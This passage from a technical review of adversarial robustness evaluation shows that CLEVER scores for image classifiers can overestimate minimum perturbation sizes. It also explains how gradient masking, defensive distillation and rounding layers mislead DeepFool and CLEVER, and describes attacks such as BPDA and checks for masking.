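The smooth margin $\gamma-t-t^2/2$ on 784 inputs, again with a radius of 5, has gradient norm $|1+t|$, which reaches its maximum of 6 at the edge of the ball. The theorem applies, so for large enough batches the maxima would follow a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint 6. But the shape parameter, which was 1.5 for the two-input test classifier, is $(784+1)/2=392.5$, and batches of 1,024 points are far too small for the maxima to follow that limiting distribution. The largest of 512,000 sampled norms would be about 1.8. A standard approximation for the maxima of bell-shaped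 data gives a fitted endpoint of about 2.2, though it would vary a lot between runs.

| Margin at the input (γ) | Bound from the exact constant | Typical CLEVER score | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| 8 | 1.33 | 3.6 | 3.12 |

The constant is equally wrong in both rows, but only the second score exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation. In that row, the boundary is far enough away that the smallest perturbation enters the steep part of the ball that the sampling missed. In the first row, the perturbation crosses the boundary before reaching the steep part, so the score is still a lower bound.

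When the maxima converge to the Gumbel family instead, the limiting distribution has no endpoint to estimate, however large the batches are. This can happen even when the norm has an upper limit. For example, suppose the limit is 1 and the norm exceeds $y$ with probability $\exp(1-1/(1-y))$ for $y$ between 0 and 1. The largest of 512,000 draws would typically be about 0.93, so a score based on it would be 8% too high.

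A ReLU network has only finitely many gradient norms, which causes a different problem. In the one-ReLU classifier with 150,528 inputs, the sampled norms are all exactly 1, so they give no evidence that the norm reaches 10 elsewhere. Once every batch includes a point from the steepest region, the batch maxima are identical and have no spread to fit a distribution to. Even in a network with enough regions to look smooth, the norms that the samples miss need not follow the trend of the sampled ones.

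### Scores above attack distances

If an attack changes the decision with a perturbation shorter than the CLEVER score, the score isn't a lower bound, however weak the attack. If the attack's perturbation is longer than the score, the score may be valid, or a better attack might disprove it.

The average untargeted scores in Weng and colleagues' experiments were all below the attack lengths. An untargeted score is the smallest of nine estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which hides many overestimates for individual classes. The targeted results expose them. Across eleven networks and three choices of target, the average L2 score exceeded the average length of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations in five of 33 comparisons:

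| Network | Target class | Carlini–Wagner attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Random | 1.923 | 2.565 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Second-ranked | 1.404 | 1.583 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Second-ranked | 1.128 | 1.383 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Second-ranked | 0.262 | 0.599 |

In L-infinity, the only conflict was again on the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer. Its average score for the second-ranked class was 0.014, while the iterated fast gradient sign method needed a perturbation of 0.013.

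The bounded-ReLU result matters most because it would mislead someone assessing a defence. Compared with the undefended convolutional network, bounded ReLUs raised the average score for the least likely class from 1.257 to 3.312, while the average length of the perturbations the attack found fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. Weng and colleagues took the higher scores to mean that the defence had made the network more resilient. But the smallest perturbations for that network can't average more than 2.349, so the average score is at least 0.96 too high.

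The results for networks with one hidden layer are puzzling. On CIFAR-10, the average scores for the least likely, random and second-ranked classes were 0.620, 0.597 and 0.599, while the attack needed perturbations of length 1.123, 0.673 and 0.262. The score barely changes while the attack length falls by three quarters, and a mistake in the experiment could explain this as easily as sampling error.

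Both of these networks passed the goodness-of-fit test on every image, even though the CIFAR-10 network's average score for the second-ranked class was more than twice the attack length. By contrast, the bounded-ReLU network's lower pass rates and unsettled scores were some warning of a problem.

An average can also look fine when many individual scores are wrong. For the ImageNet networks, Weng and colleagues counted the images whose L2 score exceeded the length of Carlini and Wagner's perturbation:

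| Network | Least likely class | Random class | Second-ranked class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 25% | 23% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| MobileNet | 4% | 2% | 0% |

They concluded that the score is accurate for most images, and noted that on Inception-v3 the scores that were too high exceeded the attack length by only a fairly small amount. This is a fair defence of CLEVER as an approximate measure of robustness, but it doesn't help someone who needs a lower bound, because nothing indicates which quarter of the images have wrong scores.

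These percentages are also the lowest that the true failure rates could be. Weng and colleagues found no L2 failures with the iterated fast gradient sign method, but only because its L2 perturbations were on average roughly three to nine times as long as those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. An attack stronger than Carlini and Wagner's would expose more failures. On Inception-v3, the average perturbation length would equal the average CLEVER score if the perturbations were about a fifth shorter. In Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' untargeted tests on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the best attack's median perturbation length was less than half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

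Later work has sometimes treated the score as a guarantee. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) presents DeepSensor, a method for generating test inputs that expose a network's errors. After retraining on these inputs, CLEVER scores rose by 0.12 on average, which the paper describes as an increase in "certified robustness". A higher CLEVER score does not certify robustness, although the networks may well have become more robust, since attacks on them also succeeded less often.

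### Comparison with exact minima

An attack can show that a CLEVER score is too high, but only the exact minimum shows by how much. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, co-written by CLEVER's two lead developers, compares CLEVER scores with exact L-infinity minima found by the verifier Reluplex for two very small MNIST networks with 20 neurons per layer. The table gives averages over 100 images, along with the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

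| Network | Target class | CLEVER | Exact minimum | CLEVER as a share of the minimum | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Second-ranked | 0.0235 | 0.0415 | 57% | 0.0438 |
| Two layers | Random | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 55% | 0.0806 |
| Two layers | Least likely | 0.0662 | 0.1171 | 57% | 0.1224 |
| Three layers | Second-ranked | 0.0223 | 0.0423 | 53% | 0.0479 |
| Three layers | Random | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 56% | 0.0811 |
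| Three layers | Least likely | 0.0566 | 0.1045 | 54% | 0.1121 |

All the average CLEVER scores are below the true minimum, as a lower bound should be. The paper calls CLEVER a good estimate that is close to the minimum, but this overstates the accuracy of scores that are little more than half of it. The attack's perturbations were only 4% to 19% longer than the minimum, so the attack estimated it more accurately than CLEVER on these networks.

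The steady ratio doesn't justify multiplying every CLEVER score by about 1.8, because average scores in the original experiments ranged from less than a tenth of the attack length to more than twice that length. The exact comparison also reports only averages, so scores on individual images could still be above the minimum.

Scores can also be too low. Reluplex doesn't handle L2, but the same paper includes L2 lower bounds from an optimisation method that replaces each ReLU with a simpler, looser constraint. These bounds are proven, unlike CLEVER scores, yet their average was higher than the average CLEVER score in four of six comparisons. On the two-layer network with random targets, for example, the proven bound averaged 0.918 and the CLEVER score 0.843. However, the optimisation took 21 to 77 seconds per image even on these tiny networks, and the paper reports that it was infeasible on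 the larger ones.

On larger networks, the available bounds are often too far apart to test a score. For a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 neurons per layer and random targets, the best proven lower bound in the paper averaged 0.0009 in the L-infinity norm, and the perturbations found by the attack averaged 0.0187. The average CLEVER score was 0.0131. The true average minimum could lie anywhere between the two bounds, so the score could be more than 14 times too high or somewhat too low.

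### Comparison with exact Lipschitz constants

A CLEVER score may be below the minimum even when the Lipschitz constant behind it is badly underestimated. To measure the error in the constant, Jordan and Dimakis developed LipMIP, which computes local Lipschitz constants exactly. It extends the approach of Tjeng and colleagues' verifier to gradient backpropagation, so an optimisation solver can search the whole ball for the largest gradient norm.

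Jordan and Dimakis ran CLEVER with 500 batches of 1,024 points and its default fitting settings. They also tried the simplest alternative, sampling 1,000 points and taking the largest gradient norm. The table shows each method's average error in estimating the constant.

| Networks | Region | Norm of the perturbation | Largest of 1,000 norms | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1s and 7s only | Ball of radius 0.1 | L-infinity | −42% | −37% |
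| MNIST, 1s and 7s only | Ball of radius 0.1 | L1 | −44% | −38% |
| MNIST, 1s and 7s only | Ball of radius 0.2 | L1 | −35% | −27% |
| Untrained, random weights, 16 inputs | Every input between 0 and 1 | L1 | −30% | −13% |
| Artificial data, 10 inputs | Every input between 0 and 1 | L-infinity | −33% | +28% |

A constant that is 37% too low makes the ratio about 59% too high, since 1/0.63 is 1.59. In the last row, a constant that is 28% too high makes the ratio about 22% too low. CLEVER's estimate can therefore be too high or too low.

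On the MNIST networks, CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as the simple method and added a fit, but reduced the error in the L-infinity test by only about five percentage points. One would expect this if random points rarely reach the steepest regions. On the artificial data, the error must come from the fit, because no sampled norm can exceed the true maximum.

These results are consistent with the scores of about 55% of the minimum. The formula itself makes the score too low, while underestimating the constant raises it, and on the tiny MNIST networks the formula had the larger effect. If the constants there were also 37% too low, the exact constants would have given only about 35% of the minimum, so part of the score's apparent accuracy would have come from underestimating the constants.

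Jordan and Dimakis also compared several estimators with the exact constant, and found that the absolute errors grew as a network trained and as its width increased. This is a reason for caution when using estimated constants to compare training stages or architectures, because the error can differ between them.

The tests are limited because the MNIST networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and the balls were centred on random points instead of images of digits. LipMIP also doesn't cover L2, the norm in which CLEVER's scores most often exceeded attack lengths. *LipBaB* (2021) presents an exact method for any L-p norm, which would make an L2 test possible. The paper lists CLEVER as a heuristic. Network size remains the main obstacle. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) describes Jordan and Dimakis's exact method as suited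 to networks of up to tens of neurons.

There seems to be no newer comparison of CLEVER with exact values. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the method and its derivation. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* lists CLEVER among efforts to compute tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, but an estimate 37% below the constant is not an upper bound.

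### Checking a score

The most useful check is to attack the same image with the same target class and norm, then compare the length of the perturbation with the CLEVER score. This has to be done image by image, because averages hide failures. If the perturbation is shorter than the score, the score is not a lower bound. Replacing only that score with the perturbation's length would be misleading, because the failure casts doubt on every score computed the same way. The report should give the share of failures and name the attack.

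An adversarial example also allows a stricter test that takes little extra computation. The test computes the gradient's dual norm at about a hundred points on the straight line from the original input to the adversarial example, provided the line stays within the sampling radius. If any of these norms exceeds the fitted endpoint, the estimated constant is too low, even if the score is still smaller than the perturbation's size. In the one-ReLU classifier, the norm on this line rises to 10, while the estimate is 1. Using the larger norm lowers the score but doesn't make it a proven bound, because the norm may be even larger away from the line.

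Repeating the estimate with different radii $R$ helps check whether the sampling is adequate. The exact Lipschitz constant can't fall as $R$ grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. If the estimate falls by more than it varies between random seeds, the estimate for the larger ball is probably too low. Sensible radii to try are the length of the perturbation found by the attack, half that length and a quarter of it. A score equal to $R$ means only that the cap took effect.

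Doubling the number of batches isn't enough to check the sample size, because the one-ReLU classifier would pass that check. The batch size also needs checking, which requires no new gradients. We can regroup the 512,000 norms from 500 batches of 1,024 into 250 batches of 2,048 or 125 of 4,096, and repeat the fit. If the endpoint keeps rising with the batch size, the fit hasn't reached the true maximum. The margin divided by the largest norm observed anywhere in the ball is also worth recording, because it is an upper bound on the ratio from the exact constant.

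The choice of images can change the result more than any of these settings. *SPADE* (2021) proposes a way to find the inputs where a network is least robust, and compares CLEVER scores on ten such images with scores on randomly chosen ones. For an MNIST network without adversarial training, the score on the selected images was more than 3,000 times smaller. Selecting the weakest images is expected to lower the average, but a gap that large means that an average over ten random images is a poor guide to the network's weakest inputs. The distribution of scores over a few hundred images is more informative, and running fewer batches can free the computing time for it.

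## How gradient masking inflates both estimates

DeepFool and CLEVER both divide a margin by the size of its gradient, so a gradient that is too small makes both results too large. Sampling error alone can make CLEVER's result too large, even when every computed gradient is accurate. Under gradient masking, the gradients themselves are useless for finding perturbations that still exist.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot et al., 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking". Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the most similar training example. The classifier's output is constant until the class changes, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The attacker can still build a smooth version of the classifier, and perturbations that fool the smooth version often fool the original.

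To show that this weakness is general, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the target's labels, then used the substitute's gradients to attack the target. One target was an MNIST network trained on fast-gradient examples with a step size of 0.15. At an attack size of 0.3, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 10% of images when it used the target's own gradients and on 39% when it used the substitute's. The attack therefore missed perturbations that worked when it relied on the target's gradients. Training the target with a step size of 0.3 removed most of this effect, and both attacks then succeeded on about 1% of images.

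### What each kind of masking does to the two methods

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examines defences whose design necessarily causes gradient masking. It distinguishes shattered gradients, stochastic (random) gradients, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because the model contains a non-differentiable operation or the computation is numerically unstable. For example, if the model rounds each pixel value, the rounding function is flat except at its jumps, so backpropagation returns zero. DeepFool's step formula then divides by zero. Without a safeguard, the code produces undefined values. If the code adds a small constant to the denominator, every step has length zero, and DeepFool stays at the original input until it reaches the iteration limit. For CLEVER, every sampled gradient norm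 is zero, so the ratio is infinite and the score is capped at the sampling radius $R$, unless the fitting routine fails first because all the samples are identical.

Some defences produce stochastic gradients by randomly altering the network or the input each time they classify. Suppose the margin is linear and each gradient that DeepFool computes is the true gradient plus fresh noise. If the noise is spread over many input dimensions and is three times as long as the true gradient, most of each step follows the noise, and the margin falls by only a tenth of the predicted amount. The noise partly cancels out over successive steps, and after about 40 steps DeepFool reaches the boundary with a perturbation roughly 20% too long. If the noise is ten times as long as the true gradient, 50 steps lower the margin by only 39% and the run fails.

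The stopping rule is also unreliable here, because a single random draw can change the class at a point that the classifier usually gets right. DeepFool may then return a length that is too short. Athalye and colleagues guarded against this in their attacks on two randomised defences by also counting an attack as successful only when the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

Randomness tends to lower a CLEVER score instead of raising it. Noise with three times the gradient's norm makes the sampled norms about 3.2 times too large, which cuts the score to less than a third of its noise-free value.

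Vanishing and exploding gradients usually occur when a defence runs a long loop before classifying, because backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. If each of 100 steps shrinks the gradient by 10%, DeepFool's first step is nearly 38,000 times too long. CLEVER's score is too high by the same factor, up to its cap. An exploding gradient makes DeepFool's steps so small that the run may never reach the boundary, and it pushes CLEVER's score towards zero.

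| Gradient | DeepFool | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Failed run or undefined values | R |
| Very small | Huge first step | Too high, often R |
| Random | Wandering path, sometimes a failed run | Usually too low |
| Very large | Tiny steps, often a failed run | Close to 0 |

DeepFool classifies the point it reaches, so a user who checks the class can recognise a failed run. If the perturbation changes the decision of a deterministic classifier, its size is a valid upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that does so, even if it is huge. CLEVER lacks this protection because it never tests whether a perturbation of any particular length changes the decision.

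### Probabilities, logits and defensive distillation

Masking can also come from a choice that the evaluator makes. With two classes and a logit margin $g$, the softmax produces two probabilities that differ by $\tanh(g/2)$. The boundary is the same, since this difference is zero exactly when $g$ is zero. Its gradient, however, is $\tfrac12\operatorname{sech}^2(g/2)\,\nabla g$, which shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident. DeepFool's first step on the probabilities therefore has length

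$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{sech}^2(g/2)\,\|\nabla g\|_2}=\frac{\sinh g}{\|\nabla g\|_2},$$

whereas on the logits it has length $g/\|\nabla g\|_2$. At the input (1, 0.5) of the test classifier, $g$ is 2 and the gradient norm is 4.472, so the step on probabilities is 0.811 long and the step on logits 0.447.

Multiplying both logits by a constant leaves every decision unchanged. It multiplies the margin and its gradient equally, so the step on logits doesn't change either. The step on probabilities does:

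| Logits multiplied by | Probability of the predicted class | First step on logits | First step on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.447 | 0.811 |
| 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.447 | 6.64 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.447 | 493 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.447 | 5.4 million |
| 100 | 1 minus about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 0.447 | 8 × 10⁸³ |

The last row holds only in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating point, a probability as small as 10⁻⁸⁷ rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero and DeepFool can't compute a step.

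In the rows above it, the step still points in the correct direction, and a line search brings its length back to 0.353. This is less reliable on images. Clipping a step of several million turns almost every pixel fully black or fully white, depending only on the sign of its gradient component, so the line search then follows a different direction.

Defensive distillation produces this kind of saturation through training. A first network is trained with its logits divided by a constant $T$, called the temperature, and its output probabilities become the training labels for a second network of the same size. The second network also trains at temperature $T$, but classifies new inputs at temperature 1. Training makes its logits about $T$ times as large to offset the division, and they stay that large at temperature 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the logits' absolute values averaged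 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T=100$.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method. It nearly eliminated successful attacks on one network. It also increased the average minimum number of input features that an attack had to change by about 800% on one of the networks. The paper attributed these gains to gradients shrinking by a factor of $10^{30}$. With a softmax, gradients shrink this much when the gap between two logits grows by only about 70, which can happen without moving the decision boundary.

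Carlini and Wagner list DeepFool among the attacks that fail on distilled networks because the gradient of the softmax output is almost always zero. This problem can be local. In their experiments with loss functions, the average gradient of one loss built on the softmax output was $2^{-20}$ around the original image but $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times as large.

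Using logits doesn't make every attack work. Papernot's attack, which changes a few pixels at a time, already used them, yet it was the one distillation had defeated most clearly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain that the attack treats all changes in logits as equally important. Raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 has practically no effect on the output, but it may lead the attack to reject a useful pixel, and larger logits make such mistakes worse. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ again, took gradients after the softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. On a distilled MNIST network, the modified attack reached the chosen target class for 96.4% of images by changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded for 86% on an ordinary network, so distillation gave no protection against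 it.

The substitute attack by Papernot and colleagues also fooled models distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The substitute was not distilled, so its gradients were usable. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attacks can evade the original method and proposes a variant to address its limitations.

CLEVER uses logits, so their larger scale cancels out of its score, as it does for DeepFool. Softmax saturation therefore can't explain why the distilled networks tested by Weng and colleagues had untargeted L2 scores that were 20% higher on MNIST and 81% higher on CIFAR-10. The attack distances rose by only 3% and 46%. Distillation may have made the networks modestly more robust, especially on CIFAR-10, but far less than the failed attacks had suggested.

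### Replacing the gradient

When a known layer blocks the gradient, an evaluator can supply a substitute for that layer alone. Athalye and colleagues call their method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. It runs the model unchanged to get its output, but replaces the troublesome layer with a smooth function during backpropagation. Many defences put a layer $h$ in front of an ordinary network $f$ and leave the image nearly the same, so that $h(x)\approx x$. The simplest stand-in for such a layer is the identity function, which gives

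$$\nabla_x f(h(x))\approx\nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=h(x)}.$$

The evaluator passes the image through the defence, computes the network's gradient at the result and applies it to the original image. This gradient is slightly wrong, so an attack usually needs more iterations. Using the smooth function for both the forward and backward passes is simpler, but it worked far less well against one defence and not at all against another.

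For random gradients, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many random draws (Expectation over Transformation). With ten draws per step, their attack reduced the robust accuracy of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units in the network, to 0% on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031. The defense's developers had tested it with a single gradient step. For loops that make gradients vanish or explode, another option is to search only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged, which avoids differentiating through it.

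The case study covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. The table shows robust accuracy for four of the seven, both as their developers reported it and under the new attacks. The perturbation budget is 0.031 in L-infinity, except for the image transformations, which use L2.

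| Defence | Gradient problem | Reported | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding an image from clean patches (ImageNet) | Shattered and random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, and BPDA attacks it by replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, which has a usable gradient. The developers reported 80% accuracy under attack, which would put the median minimum perturbation above 0.031, but the new attack shows that it is below. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding had raised the network's measured robustness but lowered its actual robustness. PixelDefend uses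 a generative model to move an image towards more probable ones before classifying it. Its developers had dismissed an attack through the whole system as impractical because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but BPDA avoided these obstacles by approximating the gradient.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, a similar method for MNIST, where BPDA succeeded on only 45% of images. A second attack found adversarial examples that a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged, but the real, imperfect version often altered them enough to make the attack fail. BPDA's failure on an image is therefore not evidence that no adversarial perturbation exists.

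DeepFool's upper bound remains valid when it uses BPDA, because it still tests each point on the real classifier. A poor gradient approximation only makes the perturbation larger or causes the run to fail. CLEVER has no such test, so any error in the approximate gradients directly affects its score.

### Goodfellow's staircase

Goodfellow used a rounding layer to argue that CLEVER has the same weakness as evaluation by attack. Take an ordinary, vulnerable network and put this function in front of it, applied to each input number:

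$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

The staircase function rounds its input up to the next of $c$ levels per unit. With $c=255$, an image looks the same after rounding, and the network remains sensitive to changes larger than a step. But the staircase is flat except at its jumps, and a random point has zero probability of landing on one. Every gradient that CLEVER samples is therefore zero, and the network gets the highest possible score, as if its output were constant.

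CLEVER's theory doesn't cover this function, because the margin's rate of change at a jump is infinite. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep but finite ramp. The resulting function satisfies the theory's conditions. As the ramps get narrower, the probability that any of a fixed number of samples lands on a ramp approaches zero.

The ramps would have to be extremely narrow for CLEVER's samples to miss them all. CLEVER's original settings draw 512,000 points, and each of the 3,072 input numbers in a CIFAR-10 image passes through the staircase, which gives about 1.57 billion chances to land on a ramp. With an L2 radius of 5, a random point typically moves each number by about 23 steps, so where the number lands within a step is effectively random. To keep the expected number of hits below one, the ramps can fill no more than about 6 parts in 10 billion of each step. At that width,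 the chance of missing every ramp is only 37%. Raising it to 99% would require ramps a hundred times narrower.

With 255 steps per unit, a ramp at the 6-in-10-billion limit is $2.5\times10^{-12}$ wide. Neighbouring 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are $6\times10^{-8}$ apart, about 24,000 times the ramp's width. Even at the first step above zero, where the spacing is finer, the gap is about 190 times the ramp's width. A 32-bit program therefore can't represent the ramp's slope, so the staircase has jumps again. A 64-bit program could represent the slope.

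Wider ramps lower the score instead. The illustration in Goodfellow's paper uses ramps that fill a fifth of each step. About 614 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would then be on a ramp at any sampled point, and their gradient components would be five times as large as without the staircase. If the network's gradient is spread evenly over the inputs, its L2 norm rises by a factor of about 2.2, so the score falls by more than half. With very narrow ramps, a single sampled value landing on a ramp would bring the score close to zero, because the fitted endpoint can't lie below any observed norm. The ramp version proves that CLEVER can fail even when the theory's conditions hold, but a plain rounding layer is the more realistic danger.

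Goodfellow also argues that no function a computer computes strictly satisfies the theory, because computers store a limited number of digits and so every such function is either constant or changes in jumps. Taken literally, this objection is too broad, since it applies even to the many ordinary networks for which backpropagation gives accurate gradients. Backpropagation can do this because it applies the formulas for derivatives and doesn't compare rounded outputs.

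In practice, the problem arises through saturation. A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the output is exactly 1 once the input exceeds about 17. The usual formula for its derivative, $s(1-s)$, then gives exactly zero. If enough units saturate, CLEVER samples gradients that are zero or far too small, even though a moderate perturbation might bring the units out of saturation.

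Goodfellow stresses that nothing warns the user when this happens. Someone who knows about a staircase can remove it before computing the score, but numerical errors are hard to predict or detect. A high score could mean that the network is robust or that the gradients have disappeared.

### The reply from CLEVER's developers

In their paper on extensions of CLEVER, Weng and colleagues replied that Goodfellow's concerns about gradient masking "can be safely eliminated" with BPDA. They also gave three other reasons why masking should matter less for CLEVER than he feared.

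CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the softmax saturation caused by defensive distillation. But Goodfellow was concerned with sigmoid units inside the network, whose gradients can vanish before the computation reaches the logits.

CLEVER also samples many random points, so it can probably reach points outside a small region around the original image where the gradients are misleading. This is an advantage over DeepFool, which takes its first step from the original image, but it doesn't help when the masking extends over the whole ball that CLEVER samples from, as it does with a rounding layer.

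The third reason is that CLEVER is meant for network designers, who have full access to the model. Weng and colleagues associate the staircase problem with attackers who lack this access and must estimate gradients from differences between outputs. Backpropagation does avoid many of the rounding errors in those differences, but it also returns zero on the flat parts of a staircase. Weng and colleagues say CLEVER gives reasonable scores "unless backpropagation fails", which leaves open how a user would know that it had failed.

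BPDA solves the staircase problem for a designer who knows about the layer. Weng and colleagues tested it on DenseNet, a 121-layer ImageNet network, with two non-differentiable layers. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75%. They used 200 batches of 1,024 points and 100 randomly chosen images, skipping any that the network misclassified. The table gives average L2 scores.

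| Target class | No transformation | Bit-depth reduction | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-ranked | 0.142 | 0.102 | 0.115 |
| Random | 0.356 | 0.262 | 0.278 |
| Least likely | 0.447 | 0.347 | 0.363 |

The transformations lowered the CLEVER scores computed with BPDA by 19% to 28%, so neither layer appeared to improve robustness. Weng and colleagues had expected little change, since BPDA gives gradients similar to the original network's. The drop may come partly from smaller margins, because both transformations degrade the image before the network classifies it.

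The experiment doesn't show whether these scores are lower bounds for the transformed networks. Weng and colleagues give only one average attack distance per target class, such as 0.206 for the second-ranked class, and no separate results for attacks through each transformation. They also don't report scores without BPDA, which would have shown how much masking BPDA removed.

### What a score with BPDA measures

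The theorem behind CLEVER uses the steepest slope of the whole classifier, including the rounding layer. Rounding makes the output jump, so that slope is infinite and the theorem guarantees only a distance of zero. BPDA uses the slope of the network behind the rounding layer instead. The score can then be a useful estimate, but even perfect sampling wouldn't make it a lower bound.

Rounding the test classifier's inputs up to the next multiple of 0.25 or 0.5 shows the difference. Both coordinates of the input (1, 0.5) are already multiples of 0.25 and 0.5, so rounding leaves its margin at 2. The table uses the L2 norm and a ball of radius 0.5. Its last column is the margin divided by the largest gradient norm in that ball, so it contains no sampling error.

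| Rounding step | True minimum | DeepFool with BPDA and a line search | CLEVER without BPDA | CLEVER with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.500 | 0.234 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.234 |

Rounding makes this classifier less robust. With steps of 0.5, any increase in the second input rounds it up from 0.5 to 1 and flips the decision, so the minimum perturbation is arbitrarily close to zero. Without BPDA, CLEVER returns the cap of 0.5, so rounding appears to improve robustness. With BPDA, it returns 0.234, which is a valid lower bound for the smaller steps but far too high for the larger ones. DeepFool with BPDA finds the weakness because the line search tests the real classifier.

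Steps this coarse exaggerate the effect, but it can also occur on images. Reducing 8 bits to 3 by setting the lower bits to zero merges 32 neighbouring brightness values into one. If the values are evenly spread, about one input value in 32 is at the bottom of its step. Darkening such a value by one brightness level lowers the value the network receives by an eighth of the full range. The score of 0.102 for bit-depth reduction does not reflect these jumps.

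BPDA also requires the evaluator to know which layer to replace. A designer who adds JPEG compression knows that it blocks gradients. But saturated hidden units, an unstable division or a training method that flattens the loss around each image may not appear in the description of the network, and finding them requires separate tests for masking. The reply by Weng and colleagues therefore addresses a known non-differentiable layer but not masking that the evaluator hasn't noticed, which was the silent failure Goodfellow had warned about.

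## Checking a measurement for gradient masking

Someone who gets a large DeepFool distance or a high CLEVER score often doesn't know whether the gradients used to compute it were reliable. The checks that need the least computation use evidence from the run itself, and stronger checks run other attacks.

A CLEVER score is wrong if any perturbation shorter than the score changes the decision. A perturbation shorter than DeepFool's does not by itself indicate gradient masking, because DeepFool's distances can be about four times too long even on networks with good gradients. If DDN or FMN, which also follow gradients, find much shorter perturbations, DeepFool's crude search is enough to explain the difference. If only attacks that don't use the network's own gradients find them, masking is the likelier cause.

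### Evidence from the run itself

Failed DeepFool runs are the easiest sign of gradient masking to count. It helps to record the gradient's norm at the original image for each failure. A zero or undefined norm suggests a flat operation, a numerical error or saturated units. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates this check by computing gradients for ten images and raising a flag if any gradient is zero or returns an error. If the gradient looks normal but the run still reaches its iteration limit, the gradients may be random or exploding. Clipping or a tiny overshoot can also cause such failures without gradient masking.

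Zero gradients also occur in networks not designed as defences. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in two classifiers for voting data after ordinary training. The models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0, and the paper traces the zero gradients to the limits of floating-point arithmetic.

A gradient can be non-zero and still wrong. An evaluator can test for this by moving the input a short distance and comparing the change in output with the slope that the gradient predicts. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a randomised defence, does this along ten random directions per image and reports mismatches of roughly 0.001 to 0.01. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. With the paper's median gradient norm of 1.67, the slope along such a direction is typically about 0.004. If the mismatches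 are absolute differences, they are about as large as the slope. Testing along the gradient's own direction is more informative, because the slope there should equal the norm. Even this test can miss a rounding layer, since the gradient and the measured change are both zero on the flat part of a step.

With CLEVER, many scores equal to the sampling radius $R$ can suggest gradient masking. They may only mean that $R$ is small, but if doubling $R$ doubles the scores too, the sampled gradients are probably close to zero. A correct score also can't exceed the distance to the nearest test image that the network puts in another class, which can be measured without gradients. In L-infinity, valid images are at most 1 apart, so a score of 5 is wrong for any classifier that puts some valid image in a different class. Masking can also inflate a score without raising it to $R$, so scores below $R$ are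 not necessarily correct.

Restarting DeepFool from slightly noisy copies of an image can reveal misleading gradients near the original. If the distances fall sharply, the gradient at the original image was misleading. Some decrease is normal even without masking, so an undefended network of the same design is a useful baseline.

Failing to improve an attack is weak evidence that a model has no gradient masking. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, found that more iterations and restarts barely lowered robust accuracy, and concluded that its model had no masking. But if a network rounds its inputs, the gradients are zero at every restart, so restarting the attack would change nothing. *MemLoss* also used AutoAttack, which is a better reason to trust its result.

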